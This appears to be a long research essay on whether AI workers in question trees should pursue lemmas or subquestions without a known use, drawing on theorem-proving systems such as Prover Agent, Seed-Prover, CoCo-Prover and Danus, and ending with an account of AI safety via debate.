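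Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 11 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractions, 70.8 with an unrelated document, 62.5 with an unrelated conversation, and 48.0 with a misleading text written to resemble the question. The harm varied greatly by task. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, each kind of distraction lowered the same model's score by between 4 and 7 points.

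The biology examples in Qin and colleagues' experiment may have done less damage because the model wrote them itself, under an instruction that called them random, and so had no reason to search them for clues. But a parent in a question tree who receives an unexpected answer may well assume that it matters. Labelling exploratory answers as exploratory might help, though Lee and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not reliably protect models. Training worked better when it rewarded models for finding the helpful information as well as for correct answers.

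If only one of the ten answers a parent receives is useful, the other nine may make her reasoning worse. This is a stronger argument for the relevance rule than the time it takes to read them. But the results give no reason to stop assistants from asking exploratory questions, as long as someone else filters the answers before they reach her.

### What carries over to reasoning models

Examples that look relevant can mislead reasoning models too. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models by showing them similar problems with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On AIME 2025, adding one example reduced accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and adding three reduced it by up to 35%. In one case, the model had to choose chairs so that no three in a row were taken. The example problem forbade adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied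 that rule to the chairs.

Wang and colleagues got better results when the model first compared the two problems and wrote down which techniques carried over, then reasoned about the new problem without seeing the example's solution. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42% with no example to 48%. Taking the most common of three independent answers, which took about as many attempts, gave 46.7%. The example helped only after the model had worked out how it applied to the new problem, and most of the gain was available without it.

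The researchers retrieved these examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reasoning model invents its own. *CODE-DITING* (2025) likewise found that plain prompts worked best for small reasoning models on a different task, judging whether code does what it should. Examples can still help newer models, however. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra, given 32 examples and with its reasoning turned off, exceeded 80% accuracy on a task about tracking positions in a graph.

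The results from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2-L therefore don't establish whether today's reasoning models benefit from an instruction to answer a side question first. The instruction would add little if these models already generate analogies and simpler cases as they reason, which they may. The older results are also weak evidence about unsolved problems, where a useful side question would be harder to find and might matter more. Theorem proving allows a more direct test, because when a system proves lemmas as clues, anyone can check whether the final proof uses them.

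## Prover Agent: lemmas proved before their use is known

*Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves lemmas, smaller results meant to help prove a larger one, before it has a plan that needs them. Theorem provers give better evidence about side questions than the prompting experiments could, because a computer can confirm that each proved lemma is true and anyone can look for it in the final proof.

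### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. The user states a claim and its assumptions, then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Lean expands these into elementary steps and checks that each one follows from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. If something fails, it reports the error and what remains to prove. The user can also write the placeholder "sorry" where a proof should go. Lean then checks everything else, so it can confirm that a theorem would follow from two lemmas before anyone has proved either. A final check ensures that the finished proof contains no placeholders or added assumptions.

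Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The company Logical Intelligence found counterexamples to 15 of the 672 statements in PutnamBench, a widely used set of university competition problems, and suggested corrections. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report in *h1* that their prover disproved one formal version of the Poincaré conjecture because that version lacked a hypothesis.

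For proofs, though, Lean comes close to the secure evaluator that Christiano thought question trees would need, so the relevance rule's main remaining benefit is saving effort.

### Three lemmas after a failed attempt

Prover Agent coordinates small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. One reasons in ordinary language, one writes Lean proofs, and one translates the statements of lemmas into Lean. The system first makes up to 50 attempts to prove the theorem directly. In each attempt, the reasoning model writes an informal proof, the prover model turns it into Lean, and Lean checks it. If every attempt fails, the system picks the one with the fewest errors, and the prover model revises it up to 50 times using the error messages.

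The reasoning model proposes three lemmas only after this. The prover makes up to 20 attempts to prove each one, ten from scratch and ten repairs. It then makes up to 100 more attempts at the theorem, now with the proved lemmas and their proofs in its prompt.

The instruction for this stage asks for lemmas "related to the theorem", which may be subgoals or special cases, and suggests substituting a particular value for a variable. It doesn't ask the model to explain how each lemma would help. Baba and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim that n² + an is even whenever n is a natural number and a is odd. A prover that doesn't know where to start might first take a = 1 and a = 3:

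n² + n = n(n + 1) and n² + 3n = n(n + 3).

In each product, one factor is even and the other is odd. The same is true of n(n + a) for any odd a, because adding an odd number to an integer changes its parity. This proves the claim. The two special cases were clues to this argument, but the proof need not mention them, so someone who read only the finished proof would not know that the prover had worked on them.

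A worker under the relevance rule could also have asked about a = 1, because "I want to see how a simple case works" is a stated use. Prover Agent is therefore only slightly more permissive than the rule, since it accepts one general reason for all its lemmas while the rule requires a specific reason for each.

Many other provers need a plan for the whole proof before they choose any lemmas. In the Draft, Sketch, and Prove method, a person or a model writes an informal proof, a language model converts it into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover fills the gaps. Every lemma is therefore part of a known plan. Baba and colleagues object that finding the plan is often the hard part, and that such systems often rely on a much larger model to find it. CoCo-Prover, described in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), even requires each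 proposed lemma to be listed with the goals it will serve.

Planning first can save a lot of work when the plan is good. In *PROOFCOMPASS* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), a large model wrote an informal proof to guide a small prover. If the prover failed, the large model picked out intermediate claims from the failed attempts and kept only those that the informal proof directly justified. With 128 attempts per problem, this solved 55.3% of MiniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, while the prover alone needed 3,200 attempts to solve 54.9%. The informal proof guided the prover from its first attempt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of filtering the claims.

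### What a lemma can reveal about the strategy

Baba and colleagues analyse two benefits of lemmas separately. The first comes from splitting up a known proof. Suppose a theorem has six independent subgoals and the prover gets each one right half the time. On average, it will get all six right in one attempt out of 64. If three lemmas cover two subgoals each, the prover needs an average of four attempts per lemma, or 12 in total, plus the work of combining them. These lemmas are ordinary components of the proof, so the relevance rule doesn't exclude them.

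The second benefit is that lemmas can help a prover choose a strategy, such as induction or splitting into cases. Let π₀(z) be the probability that the model gives to strategy z before it sees any lemmas. Its uncertainty is the entropy

H₀ = −Σ π₀(z) ln π₀(z).

Let I be the mutual information between the right strategy and the results of the lemmas, which measures how much those results reduce the uncertainty on average. Let r be the lowest chance of success with any strategy, provided that it is the right one. If the model picks a strategy at random according to its updated probabilities, then

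expected chance of success in one attempt ≥ r · exp(−H₀ + I).

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that a strategy it assigns a probability of 20% is right 20% of the time. The model then picks the right strategy with probability Σ π(z)², where π(z) is its current probability for strategy z. This sum is at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy of those probabilities. The lemmas lower the entropy from H₀ to an average of H₀ − I, which gives the bound.

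With eight equally likely strategies, H₀ is ln 8, so exp(−H₀) is 1/8. If r = 0.5, the bound without lemmas is 0.0625. Lemmas that rule out four of the eight strategies provide one bit of information (ln 2) and double the bound to 0.125. Three bits identify the strategy and raise the bound to its maximum of 0.5. A lemma whose result is unrelated to the right strategy leaves I and the bound unchanged, although proving it still takes attempts.

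The formula also supports part of the stepping-stone objection, because I measures the information provided by all the lemmas together. Suppose that two statements are each as likely to be true as false. If both are true or both are false, the right strategy is one of the first four; otherwise it is one of the last four. Learning whether one statement is true leaves all eight strategies equally likely, but learning this for both provides one bit of information. A one-step estimate counts only the gain expected from a single answer. It would be zero for both questions, so a worker who relied on it would ask neither.

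The assumption of accurate probabilities is doubtful for a real language model. If the probabilities were accurate, extra information couldn't reduce the expected chance of success, but the experiments on irrelevant context found that extra text often made models worse. Suppose induction is the right strategy and an irrelevant lemma leads the model to put 93% on something else and 1% on induction. With r = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 6.25% to 0.5%. Prover Agent also passes on only the lemmas it has proved, so the prover gets no information from a failed lemma, even if the failure was informative.

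### Results at each stage

Baba and colleagues tested the system on the 244 test problems of MiniF2F with two prover models, separately and together. The table gives the percentage solved by the end of each stage.

| Stage | Attempts so far | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Direct attempts | 50 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
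| Repairs | 100 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Lemmas and new attempts | 260 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 88.1 |

For the two provers together, the lemma stage raised the score from 86.9% to 88.1%, a gain of three problems. Each prover alone solved two more problems, including one more of the benchmark's eight induction problems, but no more of its 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On PutnamBench, the system used Goedel-Prover-V2 and solved 20 of 659 problems with 40 attempts per problem. After the lemma stage, which brought the total to 110 attempts per problem, it had solved 25.

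The lemma stage also gave the system 160 more attempts per problem on MiniF2F, including 100 at the theorem itself, so the lemmas may not explain all of the improvement. Baba and colleagues found that direct attempts stopped helping after about 80, and that lemmas still improved the score after the gains from repairs had levelled off. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved 85.7% of MiniF2F with 512 attempts, while the full system solved 86.5% with 260. On PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 22 problems with 128 attempts, and the full system solved 25. Both comparisons favour Prover Agent, but only by two or three problems, and the full system also used informal proofs and repairs. Many more attempts can make up for the lack of lemmas, since *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that the same small Goedel prover reaches 90.2% on MiniF2F with 8,192 attempts.

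Baba and colleagues also classified how lemmas had contributed to the theorems proved with their help.

| Role of the lemma | Share |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the final proof with small changes | 41.7% |
| Special case that clarified the direction | 25.0% |
| Supplied a proof technique, though its statement did not appear | 25.0% |
| The prover could not prove it | 8.3% |
| Proved but irrelevant | 0% |

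Half the lemmas therefore helped the prover find a proof without becoming part of it. The quarter that supplied a technique helped only because the prover could see their proofs, so a worker who reported only that such a lemma was true would have left out the technique.

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 12 lemmas, three for each of four theorems. The sample also leaves out the theorems that the system failed to prove. On MiniF2F, the combined provers had 32 unsolved problems before the lemma stage and 29 after it. At three lemmas per problem, about 87 lemmas contributed to no finished proof, so the absence of irrelevant lemmas from the table is weak evidence of how often an unplanned lemma is worth proving.

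### How the n = 3 case led to induction

Baba and colleagues examine one success in detail, a proof that n! < nⁿ⁻¹ for every natural number n of at least 3. The direct attempts had failed, and the reasoning model then proposed these lemmas:

- 3! < 3²
- nⁿ⁻¹ < (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n ≥ 2
- n! < (n + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ for n ≥ 3

The prover proved the first two on the first try and failed on the third, which is a slightly weaker version of the theorem. When it returned to the theorem, it checked n = 3, then 4 and 5, and settled on induction early. If the claim holds for some k, then

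(k + 1)! = (k + 1) · k! < (k + 1) · kᵏ⁻¹ < (k + 1) · (k + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ = (k + 1)ᵏ,

so it also holds for k + 1. In the failed attempt that Baba and colleagues chose for comparison, the prover tried several approaches before it reached induction, and then could not work out the details in Lean. They conclude that the lemmas helped it find the strategy.

However, the lemmas may have helped more with writing the proof in Lean than with choosing induction. In both runs, the prover could see that the theorem was named "induction". The failed attempt eventually reached the same inductive step, including the inequality in the second lemma, but left it to general-purpose tactics, and Lean rejected the proof. The successful attempt proved that inequality explicitly, using the technique from the second lemma.

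The first lemma is also the base case of the induction, and the second is the main inequality in the inductive step. The prover had not yet planned this proof when it proved them. They are stepping stones in the sense that their exact use became clear later, but anyone who thought of induction would have asked for both.

### Seed-Prover's pool of 5,000 conjectures

Three lemmas per problem is very little exploration. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a much larger version of the idea, which ByteDance used at the 2025 IMO. In the setting that uses the most compute, the system begins by listing possible properties of the problem without choosing an approach. If the problem asks about an unknown function, the list might include conjectures that the function is injective, increasing or periodic. A model proposes 10 to 50 conjectures at a time, until there are about 5,000.

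Seed-Prover then tries to prove or disprove every conjecture. It moves the ones it proves into a pool of lemmas and proposes further conjectures based on them. After several days, the pool holds thousands of lemmas. The system scores each one by how often attempts to prove it succeeded, the length of its proof, and another model's rating of its relevance. It discards lemmas that are unrelated or have short proofs, and gives several hundred of the best to the prover for the main theorem. ByteDance's researchers found that lemmas with a low success rate were often crucial, so keeping only the easy ones would have excluded some of the most useful.

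Seed-Prover thus applies its strictest relevance filter after proving the lemmas. This keeps most irrelevant lemmas from the final prover, but the exploration takes a lot of compute. The setting used for each conjecture allows the equivalent of 64 to 256 proof attempts, so 5,000 conjectures could take the equivalent of 320,000 to 1.28 million attempts at results that may never appear in the proof.

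The best evidence for the pool comes from the IMO. ByteDance ran this setting in parallel with a lighter one that worked only on the theorem and on lemmas from its attempted proofs. The lighter setting proved Problem 5. Problems 1, 3 and 4 required the pool, and the proof of Problem 1 came after the deadline. The setting with the pool also used far more computation, so these results don't show how much of the difference was due to exploration. The benchmark scores add little because Seed-Prover rarely used the pool on them. It solved 331 of 657 PutnamBench problems without the pool. On each half of MiniF2F, it used the pool only for the one problem still unsolved, and it solved one of those two.

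ByteDance's separate geometry system relaxed the filter in another way. Geometry proofs often depend on an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. The model that proposes these constructions is given the diagram but not the statement to be proved. After each proposal, a fast program derives every fact it can and checks whether the statement is among them. The researchers said that leaving out the goal made training and solving more manageable. They also dropped a second model that estimated how many steps remained, because its errors could harm a long search, much as the fitness score did in the deceptive maze. The proposing model had still learned from millions of problems which constructions tend to be needed, so its proposals weren't arbitrary.

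Within five months, ByteDance returned to planning first. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a successor that writes a full proof in ordinary language, converts it into an outline of lemmas, and proves the lemmas separately. If it disproves a lemma, it revises the outline. If it can't prove a lemma, it splits that lemma in the same way. It solved 88% of PutnamBench. Its researchers said that language models had become much better at writing rigorous informal proofs, which makes it more reasonable to expect a good plan at the start. The prover had also improved, so the score doesn't show that planning works better than a pool of conjectures.

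None of these systems tests the kind of stepping stone that modularity was for Fermat's Last Theorem. Prover Agent prompts a model for related lemmas, Seed-Prover starts from properties of the problem and discards unrelated results, and the geometry model works on the given diagram. Baba and colleagues also did not run a control like the random examples in the prompting experiments, such as giving the prover correct lemmas from other problems.

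### Where the benchmarks stand now

Provers have since solved nearly everything on both benchmarks. Moalla and colleagues left MiniF2F out of their October 2026 tests because modern models essentially saturate it. By the end of September, the PutnamBench leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026) listed several systems that had solved all 672 problems. One of them, Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover, averaged about 18 lemmas per proof.

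Such systems may no longer need rules about lemmas. The h1 prover, built by Moalla and colleagues, gives a general-purpose model access to Lean and keeps it working until it succeeds or the budget runs out. The model can state any lemmas in any order. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 PutnamBench problems in one run each, and extra attempts solved the other two. The team also compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which plans a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. With the same cheap model, h1 solved 598 problems for an estimated $1.08 each, while Goedel-Architect solved 597 for $1.47.

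This comparison is evidence against imposing a plan from outside, but it doesn't show that models benefit from lemmas with no known use, since h1's model was free to plan too. A new experiment on such lemmas would need harder problems, because h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, and 14 of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

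The freedom also makes the work harder to evaluate. The longest of h1's successful attempts ran for 95 hours, and the longest proof had 7,124 lines. Lean can verify that such a proof is correct, but an overseer can't use that check to determine which of those hours were worthwhile.

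## CoCo-Prover: lemmas that must name their use

CoCo-Prover, an October 2026 system for proving that computer programs meet their specifications, comes close to applying the relevance rule. Its planner must name the goals that each proposed lemma will serve. An overseer who wonders why the system spent money on a lemma can look up its declared purpose, which she couldn't learn from Lean's approval of a finished proof.

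*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* includes the planner's instructions. Each proposed lemma must have a header that describes it, lists the lemmas its proof will need, and includes a "used_in" field listing the theorems and lemmas that will use it. The planner should check the existing lemmas first and prefer statements that several goals can share. According to the instructions, if the planner leaves a goal out of "used_in", the prover working on that goal can't use the lemma.

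This requirement is weaker than the relevance rule in one respect, because the planner names the goals without having to explain how the lemma would help them. It is also broader, because a lemma in CoCo-Prover can serve any goal that leads to one of the required theorems, while a worker in a question tree has to help with the question directly above hers. The assistant who discovered that the bridge's steel was too thin could have named the safety question as the use of her finding, but only if she knew that somebody was asking it.

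### Turning an obstacle into a lemma

One test problem concerns a function that returns the numbers from 0 to n separated by spaces, such as "0 1 2 3". The system has to prove that splitting this text at the spaces gives back the same numbers in order. Lean's library had no theorem stating that splitting a text undoes joining it. The planner therefore proposed a lemma that covered this function and named the main theorem as its use. To prove that lemma, it proposed two more: that splitting undoes joining as long as no piece contains a space, and that a written number never contains a space. The first of these led to lemmas about lists of characters and eventually about how Lean moves through a text byte by byte. The final proof used nine lemmas, and the system proved each one once.

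With GPT-5.6-Terra as its language model, CoCo-Prover cost $2.36 to run on this problem. OpenAI's coding agent Codex used the same model and found a similar set of lemmas, but cost $8.67, mostly for rereading its growing transcript. Humanize, a prover that starts a fresh worker each round, failed eight times before it succeeded and cost $10.74 in total. Its workers kept reporting the same missing facts but didn't state them as separate lemmas to prove.

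All nine lemmas were components, and their use was clear because the system had run into the obstacle first. The example shows why it helps to write down what is missing, but it includes no lemma whose use became clear only later.

### The proof graph and the router

CoCo-Prover keeps its work in a graph with two levels. The upper level contains the theorems and lemmas, with an arrow from each lemma to everything whose proof or plan uses it. The target theorems are the roots. The lower level records the goals within each proof and the steps the system has tried. If a step splits a goal into subgoals, the system must prove all of them, but it needs only one working step for each goal.

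A scheduler that doesn't use a language model lists the goals that are ready for work. A goal is ready once every lemma it relies on has a well-formed statement, even if that lemma has no proof yet. The scheduler leaves out lemmas with no path to a root, so the rule applies both when the planner proposes a lemma and when the system decides what to work on.

A language model called the router then chooses what to buy. It picks a group of related goals, a specialist to work on them, and how much reasoning to pay for. One specialist runs Lean's automatic proof search, which costs nothing in model fees. The others write proofs, propose lemmas, or review failures. The system's aim is to maximise the expected value of

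1[solved] − λC,

where the first term is 1 if it proves everything and 0 if it doesn't, C is the total cost, and λ is a small positive number. With λ = 0.001, a solved task that cost $20 scores 0.98, while an unsolved task that cost $5 scores −0.005. Success therefore matters much more than cost, and cost decides between plans that are about equally likely to succeed.

The router can't calculate this value for every possible action, so it follows written rules, which it may revise as results come in. The first rule is to compare the actions that are equally likely to leave every theorem provable and choose the one with the lowest expected cost for the whole remaining task.

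The rule covers the whole task, which matters because a lemma can be worth proving for two goals but not for one. Suppose two goals each take 5 units of work to prove directly, and a lemma that takes 6 would leave no further work on either. Proving the lemma takes more work than proving one goal directly, but less than the 10 units needed to prove both. The CoCo-Prover paper proves that a router that sees only the first goal can't make the best choice both when the second goal exists and when it doesn't. A worker who sees only her own question has the same difficulty, because she doesn't know who else could use the answer.

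### Admission tests and rollback

A false lemma can waste a lot of money, since the system may build other proofs on it before anyone discovers the mistake. Before it admits a lemma, CoCo-Prover checks that the statement is well formed and that the lemma doesn't depend on itself through a chain of others. It then tries random values in the statement. If these don't refute it, a language model suggests cases more likely to do so, such as a one-element list or an index at the end of a list. If a counterexample turns up, the lemma goes back to the planner for revision. A lemma that passes these tests becomes provisional, and the system can use it in other proofs. It becomes stable only when Lean has accepted its proof and everything the proof depends on is stable too.

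In a task about intervals of whole numbers, for example, the planner proposed a lemma that inserting an interval into a list always produces a list of nonempty intervals. The check showed that this fails if the list already contains an empty interval. The planner added the condition that the list contains no empty intervals, and the revised lemma had exactly the form the next proof needed. However, the tests can miss mistakes. They were inconclusive for three of the nine lemmas in the problem about joined numbers, and the system admitted those lemmas anyway.

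These tests check whether a lemma is false. The system has no automatic check for whether a lemma would help with its declared goals, so that declaration is only as reliable as the planner's judgment.

When a lemma turns out to be false, CoCo-Prover reopens only the work that depended on it. Suppose the system has spent $2 and $3 on two proofs that use a provisional lemma, and $4 on a third that doesn't. If the lemma fails, it must revisit the first two proofs but can keep the third. The router receives the $5 at-risk total while the lemma is still provisional, and a large total is a reason to settle the lemma before building more on it.

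The specialist that reviews failures can also go back to an earlier point if a goal is false or has become much harder than necessary. It must give a reason, including a counterexample if it considers the goal false. The system keeps these reasons to avoid repeating the same approach. In the 56-theorem task about intervals, the specialist went back 52 times, mostly because the system had expanded a recursive definition too far to use induction.

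CoCo-Prover proved all 56 theorems for about $19. It admitted 56 lemmas, and all but one appear in the final proof. One lemma supported 31 of the theorems, directly or through other lemmas. The developers chose to present this successful run, and the count doesn't show whether each lemma served the goals it originally named.

### What the tests of CoCo-Prover measured

The largest advantage was on Vero, a benchmark of 43 tasks based on software repositories, each with many theorems that share definitions. The developers compared CoCo-Prover with a general coding agent from each language model's maker, and allowed eight hours and $60 per task.

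| Language model | Tasks solved by CoCo-Prover | Tasks solved by the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 0 |

Humanize came closer to CoCo-Prover on three benchmarks with one function per problem. With GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.5-Flash, CoCo-Prover solved at least as many problems as Humanize and cost 1.3% to 30.9% less on the problems both solved. However, with these two models, CoCo-Prover took longer on average than the coding agents because it waits for Lean to check each piece of work before choosing the next.

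CoCo-Prover differs from its competitors in many ways besides the naming requirement, so the developers also tested it with one part removed at a time. They used Gemini-3.5-Flash on 30 problems, ten from each of the three single-function benchmarks. The complete system solved all 30 in each of three runs, at an average cost of $110.94. Without the lemma planner, it solved 27 and cost $157.06, 41.6% more. With a fixed order of actions in place of the router, it solved 29 and cost 39.9% more than the complete system. The complete system's cost varied by less than 10% between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain either increase.

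The first of these results shows that lemmas are useful, but not whether the planner should have to name their uses, because removing the planner removed lemmas altogether. The developers did not test the planner without the "used_in" field. It might have proposed much the same lemmas, or many more that were not needed.

### Why the rule suits program verification

A planner can name a lemma's use more easily when the goals already exist. In program verification, the system has all the theorems from the start, and they concern functions and data types that the task defines. Proofs tend to follow the structure of the program. For instance, if a program sorts a list by inserting one element at a time, a proof about sorting will probably need a lemma about insertion.

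Most goals in this kind of work are routine, but a few are hard enough to decide whether the whole proof succeeds, and these can take ingenuity. A proof about a loop may need the right invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and the program may give little indication of what it is. But the system has identified the goal that needs the invariant before it starts looking for one. Its only task is to certify the program, so it gains nothing from a result that no theorem needs, though a mathematician might be glad to have one.

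The developers also work out when the system would lose nothing by ignoring lemmas without a named use. Their main condition is that it can postpone the work until a use appears, with no more effort and the same chance of success. This is plausible for a lemma about digits and spaces, which will be no harder to prove later.

It is much less plausible when people discover the use only because they already have the result, as happened with modularity and Fermat's Last Theorem. Requiring a known use before pursuing a result can therefore prevent people from discovering that use.

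### Questions that are worth asking only together

A poor estimate of a question's value may exclude it even when someone can foresee a use for it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each step of a program's search as a decision with costs and benefits. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their general definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of all this computation.

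Considering every way of continuing is usually impractical, so Russell and Wefald used the one-step estimate, which values each step as if it were the last. Their program for the board game Othello used this estimate and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. But they also showed that the assumption behind the estimate does not hold in general.

Suppose a solution is worth 100 points and asking each of two questions subtracts 10 points. A worker has a 0.2 chance of finding the solution if she asks at most one question, and a 0.8 chance if she asks both.

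| Questions asked | Chance of a solution | Expected value before costs | Cost | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Either one alone | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Asking either question alone loses 10, but asking both gains 40. A worker who uses the one-step estimate will ask neither, although if she already had one of the answers, the same estimate would show a gain of 50 from asking the other question.

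In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved that if the one-step estimate favours more computation, the best policy also continues, provided that the probabilities are accurate. But relying on the estimate tends to mean stopping too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. In a question tree, a filter based on this estimate would be good at preventing waste but bad at recognising questions that depend on each other.

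*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that asking the question that provides the most information can also be a bad choice. Suppose a worker has to guess two independent facts. The first is equally likely to be true or false, and a wrong guess about it carries a loss of 1. The second has a 20% chance of being true, and a wrong guess carries a loss of 10. Learning the first provides one bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.5. Learning the second provides only 0.72 bits but reduces the expected loss by 2. The more informative question is worth only a quarter as much because information measures how uncertain the worker is, not how much a mistake would matter.

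CoCo-Prover's objective avoids the mistake in the one-step estimate. It values a purchase by its cost and by the best the system can do afterwards, so it would credit the first of the paired questions with the full gain of 40. The one-step estimate excludes these questions, but the relevance requirement alone would not, because both are meant to help with the root question. A worker under that requirement could ask for the first answer by explaining that she needs it together with the second. In practice, the router's judgment has to stand in for the objective, and CoCo-Prover's developers do not prove that the router's choices are close to optimal.

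The worker doesn't need to be sure what the second question is. Suppose she expects to find it with probability p once she has the first answer. The first question costs 10 and gives her a chance p of gaining another 50, so it is worth asking if p is greater than 0.2. She can justify this kind of exploration in advance.

But she needs some basis for choosing p, and nobody had one for modularity in 1960. Tuisov lists this as a limitation of the whole approach, which needs a model to predict the results of computations nobody has done yet and may rank those computations wrongly if the model is wrong. Looking further ahead helps with combinations of questions that somebody can imagine, but not with results that nobody can foresee.

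### Danus: facts that need no declared use

Rollback requires a record of which earlier results each result depends on, but not of what the result is for. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics in which three to nine workers write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A separate language model, the verifier, checks each proof. If it accepts the proof, the result goes into a shared fact graph with a list of the earlier facts the proof uses. The worker doesn't have to say what the new fact will be used for.

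Danus still gives its workers some direction. A main agent assigns them tasks, such as proving a lemma, looking for a counterexample or studying a simple case, and reviews their progress every hour or two. Plans, promising ideas and failed attempts go into a shared memory. Workers can learn about ideas from this memory, but its contents don't count as proved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this as separating "truth from awareness".

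If somebody later finds that a fact is wrong, Danus revokes it and every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly. This happened once in the six problems that Liu and colleagues report. Danus had relied on a publication with a faulty definition of "nilpotent", and after human experts found the mistake, the system withdrew 23 facts and rebuilt the proof.

Revocation matters because the risk of an error grows with the length of a proof. One of the theorems rests on 664 facts. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there would be only about a 51% chance that all of them were right. Lean would remove most of this risk, but Danus uses a language model to check its proofs, so its experts still have to review the finished paper. They typically needed a week or two to check what the system had produced in a day or two.

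For four of the problems, Liu and colleagues report how many facts Danus verified and how many the final theorem depends on.

| Problem | Verified facts | Facts supporting the theorem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent classes of matroids | 3,157 | 664 | 21% |
| An index conjecture for foliations | 784 | 77 | 10% |
| Symmetry of singularities | 687 | about 10 | about 1.5% |
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | 100 | 37 | 37% |

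In CoCo-Prover's task about intervals, 55 of 56 lemmas entered the final proof. The contrast with Danus fits what one would expect from a rule about declared uses, but the comparison isn't controlled. Danus was working on unsolved research problems, and neither team tried its system both with and without the rule. Some of the unused facts belonged to other lines of attack on the same problem and may have helped the main agent decide which line to follow. The fact graph records only logical dependence, so a clue that led a worker to the right method would look the same as a fact that led nowhere.

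The matroid problem is the closest test of the design. Liu and colleagues gave the same problem to Rethlas, an earlier system that used the same worker and verifier models but kept the whole argument in a single document. Rethlas failed in all three attempts, while Danus found a proof after seven workers had searched for about five days. Danus also ran several workers at once and had a main agent that could consult GPT-5.5-pro, a stronger model. The result therefore supports the combination of these features but does not show that facts without a declared use made the difference.

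Danus remains more accountable than its many unused facts might suggest, because an expert who wants to check the matroid theorem can follow the dependencies back to the 664 facts that support it and ignore the other 2,493. She can't use the same record to decide whether those 2,493 were worth producing. She could learn something about why the workers pursued them from the tasks the main agent assigned, but only at the level of whole tasks, not individual facts.

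The freedom to add facts also did not lead Danus to every idea it needed. On the index conjecture, it divided the problem into five classes and solved three by a method the experts had not expected. It stalled on the other two until an expert suggested using the foliated minimal model program, a recently developed set of techniques. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a solution requires an idea beyond what any single call to a model would propose, adding workers and time only makes the system collect shallow results without making progress.

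## Debate: finding the questions outside the tree

The expert who helped Danus when it was stuck only had to name a technique, not explain how they thought of it. Debate deliberately separates ideas from how they were found in the same way. Two AI models find their arguments by whatever means their training has given them, and a human judge checks one disputed step.

### One path through the argument

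*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One model's gain is the other's loss. The models learn by self-play, much as AlphaZero learned Go. They debate copies of themselves repeatedly, with the judge's verdicts as their reward.

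Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints about weather, beaches and prices, but the debate follows a single path through it. If each model attacks the weakest points in the other's case, how that path ends is evidence about the whole tree.

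Debate can settle questions that the judge could never work through herself. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a million, and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only short computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In the primes example, though, the method works only if Bob knows which half is wrong in each round.

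Debate also differs from amplification in how a model learns to find questions. In amplification, the model learns to ask subquestions by imitating a human who splits up problems. A debater learns by trying to win, so debate can work even when no human could find a good subquestion. Irving and colleagues add that amplification would gain the same advantage if its questioner also trained as an adversary, looking for inconsistencies in the answers. The advantage therefore comes from how the questioner learns, and a question tree could share it.

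### Harth's seven claims

Harth, who doubts that question trees can be superintelligent, is more hopeful about debate because it avoids the alternating problem. A worker in a tree has an hour to discover what to ask, whereas debaters have already found a decomposition and the judge only has to follow it. Harth put the chance that debate would not fail for fundamental reasons at about 80%, though this includes cases where it fails for practical reasons first.

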